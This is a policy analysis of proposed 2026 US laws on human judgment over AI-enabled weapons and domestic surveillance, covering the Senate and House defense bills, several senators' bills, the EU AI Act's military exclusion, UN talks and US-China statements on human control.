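The draft and Anthropic's red line on weapons are closer than they appear in the table. Anthropic objected to weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, so a supervised drone might satisfy both. They differ on drones that a person could supervise but nobody is watching, perhaps because one operator has two hundred of them.

The effect of these rules would also depend on the officials who apply them. The Coons-Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. Before prototyping or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify that a design leaves room for human judgment. Emil Michael, who led the campaign against Anthropic's limits, currently holds that post. Under the committee's draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work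 against an enemy who adapts. Arms Control Today notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The rival bills

Other Democrats proposed stricter or more detailed rules. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The commander would have to "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which is a duty to act rather than just a feature of the equipment. OpenAI's contractual ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where a rule requires human control. The bill's use of the word "control" might trigger that ban, while the committee's "judgment" and "responsibility" might not.

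Schiff's bill would also bar an unmanned weapon that loses contact with its operators from selecting and attacking any target that an authorized person had not already chosen. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. This would be a serious disadvantage for the military, because jamming is one of the main reasons to want a drone that can choose its own targets. The bill also requires AI in these weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Hegseth could still rewrite the principles, but the law would still require the old ones. OpenAI could have used similar wording in its contract.

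Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed requiring written approval from a senior official. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Pentagon would designate certain applications as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting and the analysis of individual people in the United States. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to find in writing that the application had passed testing, legal review and other checks. The bill's definitions fit the contested surveillance use very well, because they cover any "dossier, watchlist, score, profile" or similar record organized around an identifiable person, as well as the use of data over time to map someone's habits and associations.

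Representative Don Beyer's bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would place any use of force involving AI under "human command responsibility", with exceptions. Commanders are already responsible for what their units do, so this wording may add little unless the rest of the law specifies what a commander must check.

### The House and the December text

The House proposal came earlier and requires less. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a May subcommittee draft that would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to include "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operators to intervene, and appropriate requirements for audits. The draft does not prohibit any use of AI, and it lets the Pentagon decide the content of nearly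 every rule the department would have to follow.

In one respect, though, the House draft goes further than the directive, because it covers AI that only supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for developing targets and matching weapons to them. A language model that suggests a school as a target would fall under the new policies even if a person orders the strike. Anthropic's red line doesn't cover that case. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blamed the Minab strike on people who failed to update a database and others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". A neighboring section of the House draft would speed up deployment further, aiming to get new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

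While the House Armed Services Committee was preparing to debate its bill, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked the committee and its Senate counterpart to guarantee that members of the armed forces make the final decision on lethal autonomous weapons. The letter cited Vice President JD Vance, who had called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands, so the principle has support inside the administration. The House committee approved the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails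 on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards.

On December 8, both chambers released new versions, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they still differed. In the House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the title on research and testing has a section on autonomy in unmanned ships but none on human responsibility for the use of force. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate's rules, because the House had put its own autonomy policy in the title on cyberspace. The June provisions remain a proposal unless they appear in the act that the president signs. Readers can check that act for the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" and the ban on profiling individuals.

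### Surveillance, reporting and retaliation

Klare reports that NSPM-11 bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. But officials can authorize surveillance, and buying location records is generally lawful, so the rule does not settle the main dispute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have done more, but it covered law-enforcement agencies and the intelligence community, and might not have applied to an ordinary military command.

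A bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use*). Contractors' reports could reveal that a model is dangerous, but they would do little to reveal dangerous use by the Pentagon unless they also covered how it uses the model.

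Protecting a supplier that refuses certain uses would require a different law. Congress could amend the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act so that a company's openly disclosed contract term does not by itself count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy another model, but it could no longer make its contractors drop the company's products. No such bill appears to have reached a vote in either chamber. Without this change, a new limit on the two contested uses would settle only those uses, and the next company to refuse a different one would be in Anthropic's position.

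### How far a statute binds an army

A statute has a great advantage over a pledge because it determines which uses are lawful. If Congress banned a use, every contract with an any-lawful-use clause, including Nvidia's, would immediately exclude it, even though the Pentagon fought to keep that limit out. An officer ordered to break the limit would also have a legal reason to refuse, which a company's policy can't provide.

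But the executive branch interprets the law first, and often in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because some would turn out to be. The public learned of the program in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. A federal appeals court rejected the government's interpretation in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. The statute failed to prevent mass collection for about nine years, although it did provide grounds for stopping it. A law requiring "appropriate" human judgment would leave at least as much room for interpretation as "relevant" did.

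A president may also claim that Congress can't dictate how to fight a war. When George W. Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, he wrote that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief. A future president could say the same about a rule on drones, but it would be harder to say about a rule on files about Americans at home.

Waivers and exceptions in several of the 2026 bills leave another gap. Schiff's bill exempts some systems from advance review. Gillibrand's normally requires notice to Congress 15 days before the first deployment of a high-consequence application, but allows notice up to 48 hours afterward in "extraordinary circumstances." Such circumstances are most likely during a war, when a thousand strikes can take place in 24 hours, before notice is due.

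Few people could sue over a violation. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their own messages. An American whose records a model had analyzed in secret would face the same problem. Victims abroad would also struggle to sue. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a claim over a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed, because courts may not second-guess such a military decision. Congress can create a right to sue, as it did for some victims of illegal wiretapping, but the state-secrets privilege may still keep the evidence out of court.

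Spending limits are harder to weaken through interpretation. Congress could bar the use of funds to buy Americans' location records without a warrant. An auditor can find the invoice for a purchase but would find almost no record of how well an officer exercised judgment. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available also risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. §§ 1341 and 1350). Spending limits would suit surveillance better than weapons, because the Pentagon can use a drone autonomously without buying anything new.

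### The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

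The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so it does not cover every system an army uses. If a police force borrowed a military system to identify faces in a crowd, the act would apply to that use. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilians also keeps its duties under the act. But a developer could not cite the act to refuse a defense ministry's request for target recommendations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not help either, since it excludes national defense. European armies remain subject to human-rights law, the law of war and their own national rules, most of which legislators wrote without language models in mind.

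### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. Many of them favor banning autonomous weapons that states can't use in compliance with the law of war and requiring human judgment and control over the rest. This approach resembles the Senate's draft more than Anthropic's red line, because some weapons that select their own targets would remain legal.

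The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution called for more consultations and created no limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there is still none. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Because the talks concern weapons, a treaty that came out of them would not protect anyone from mass surveillance.

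### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China moved closer to a shared position on AI in 2026, though mostly in what they said. After a September summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

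US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. Being "involved" could also mean as little as switching a weapon on. The two countries' firmest written commitment is still an older, much narrower one. The White House's account of a November 2024 meeting between President Joe Biden and Xi recorded that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
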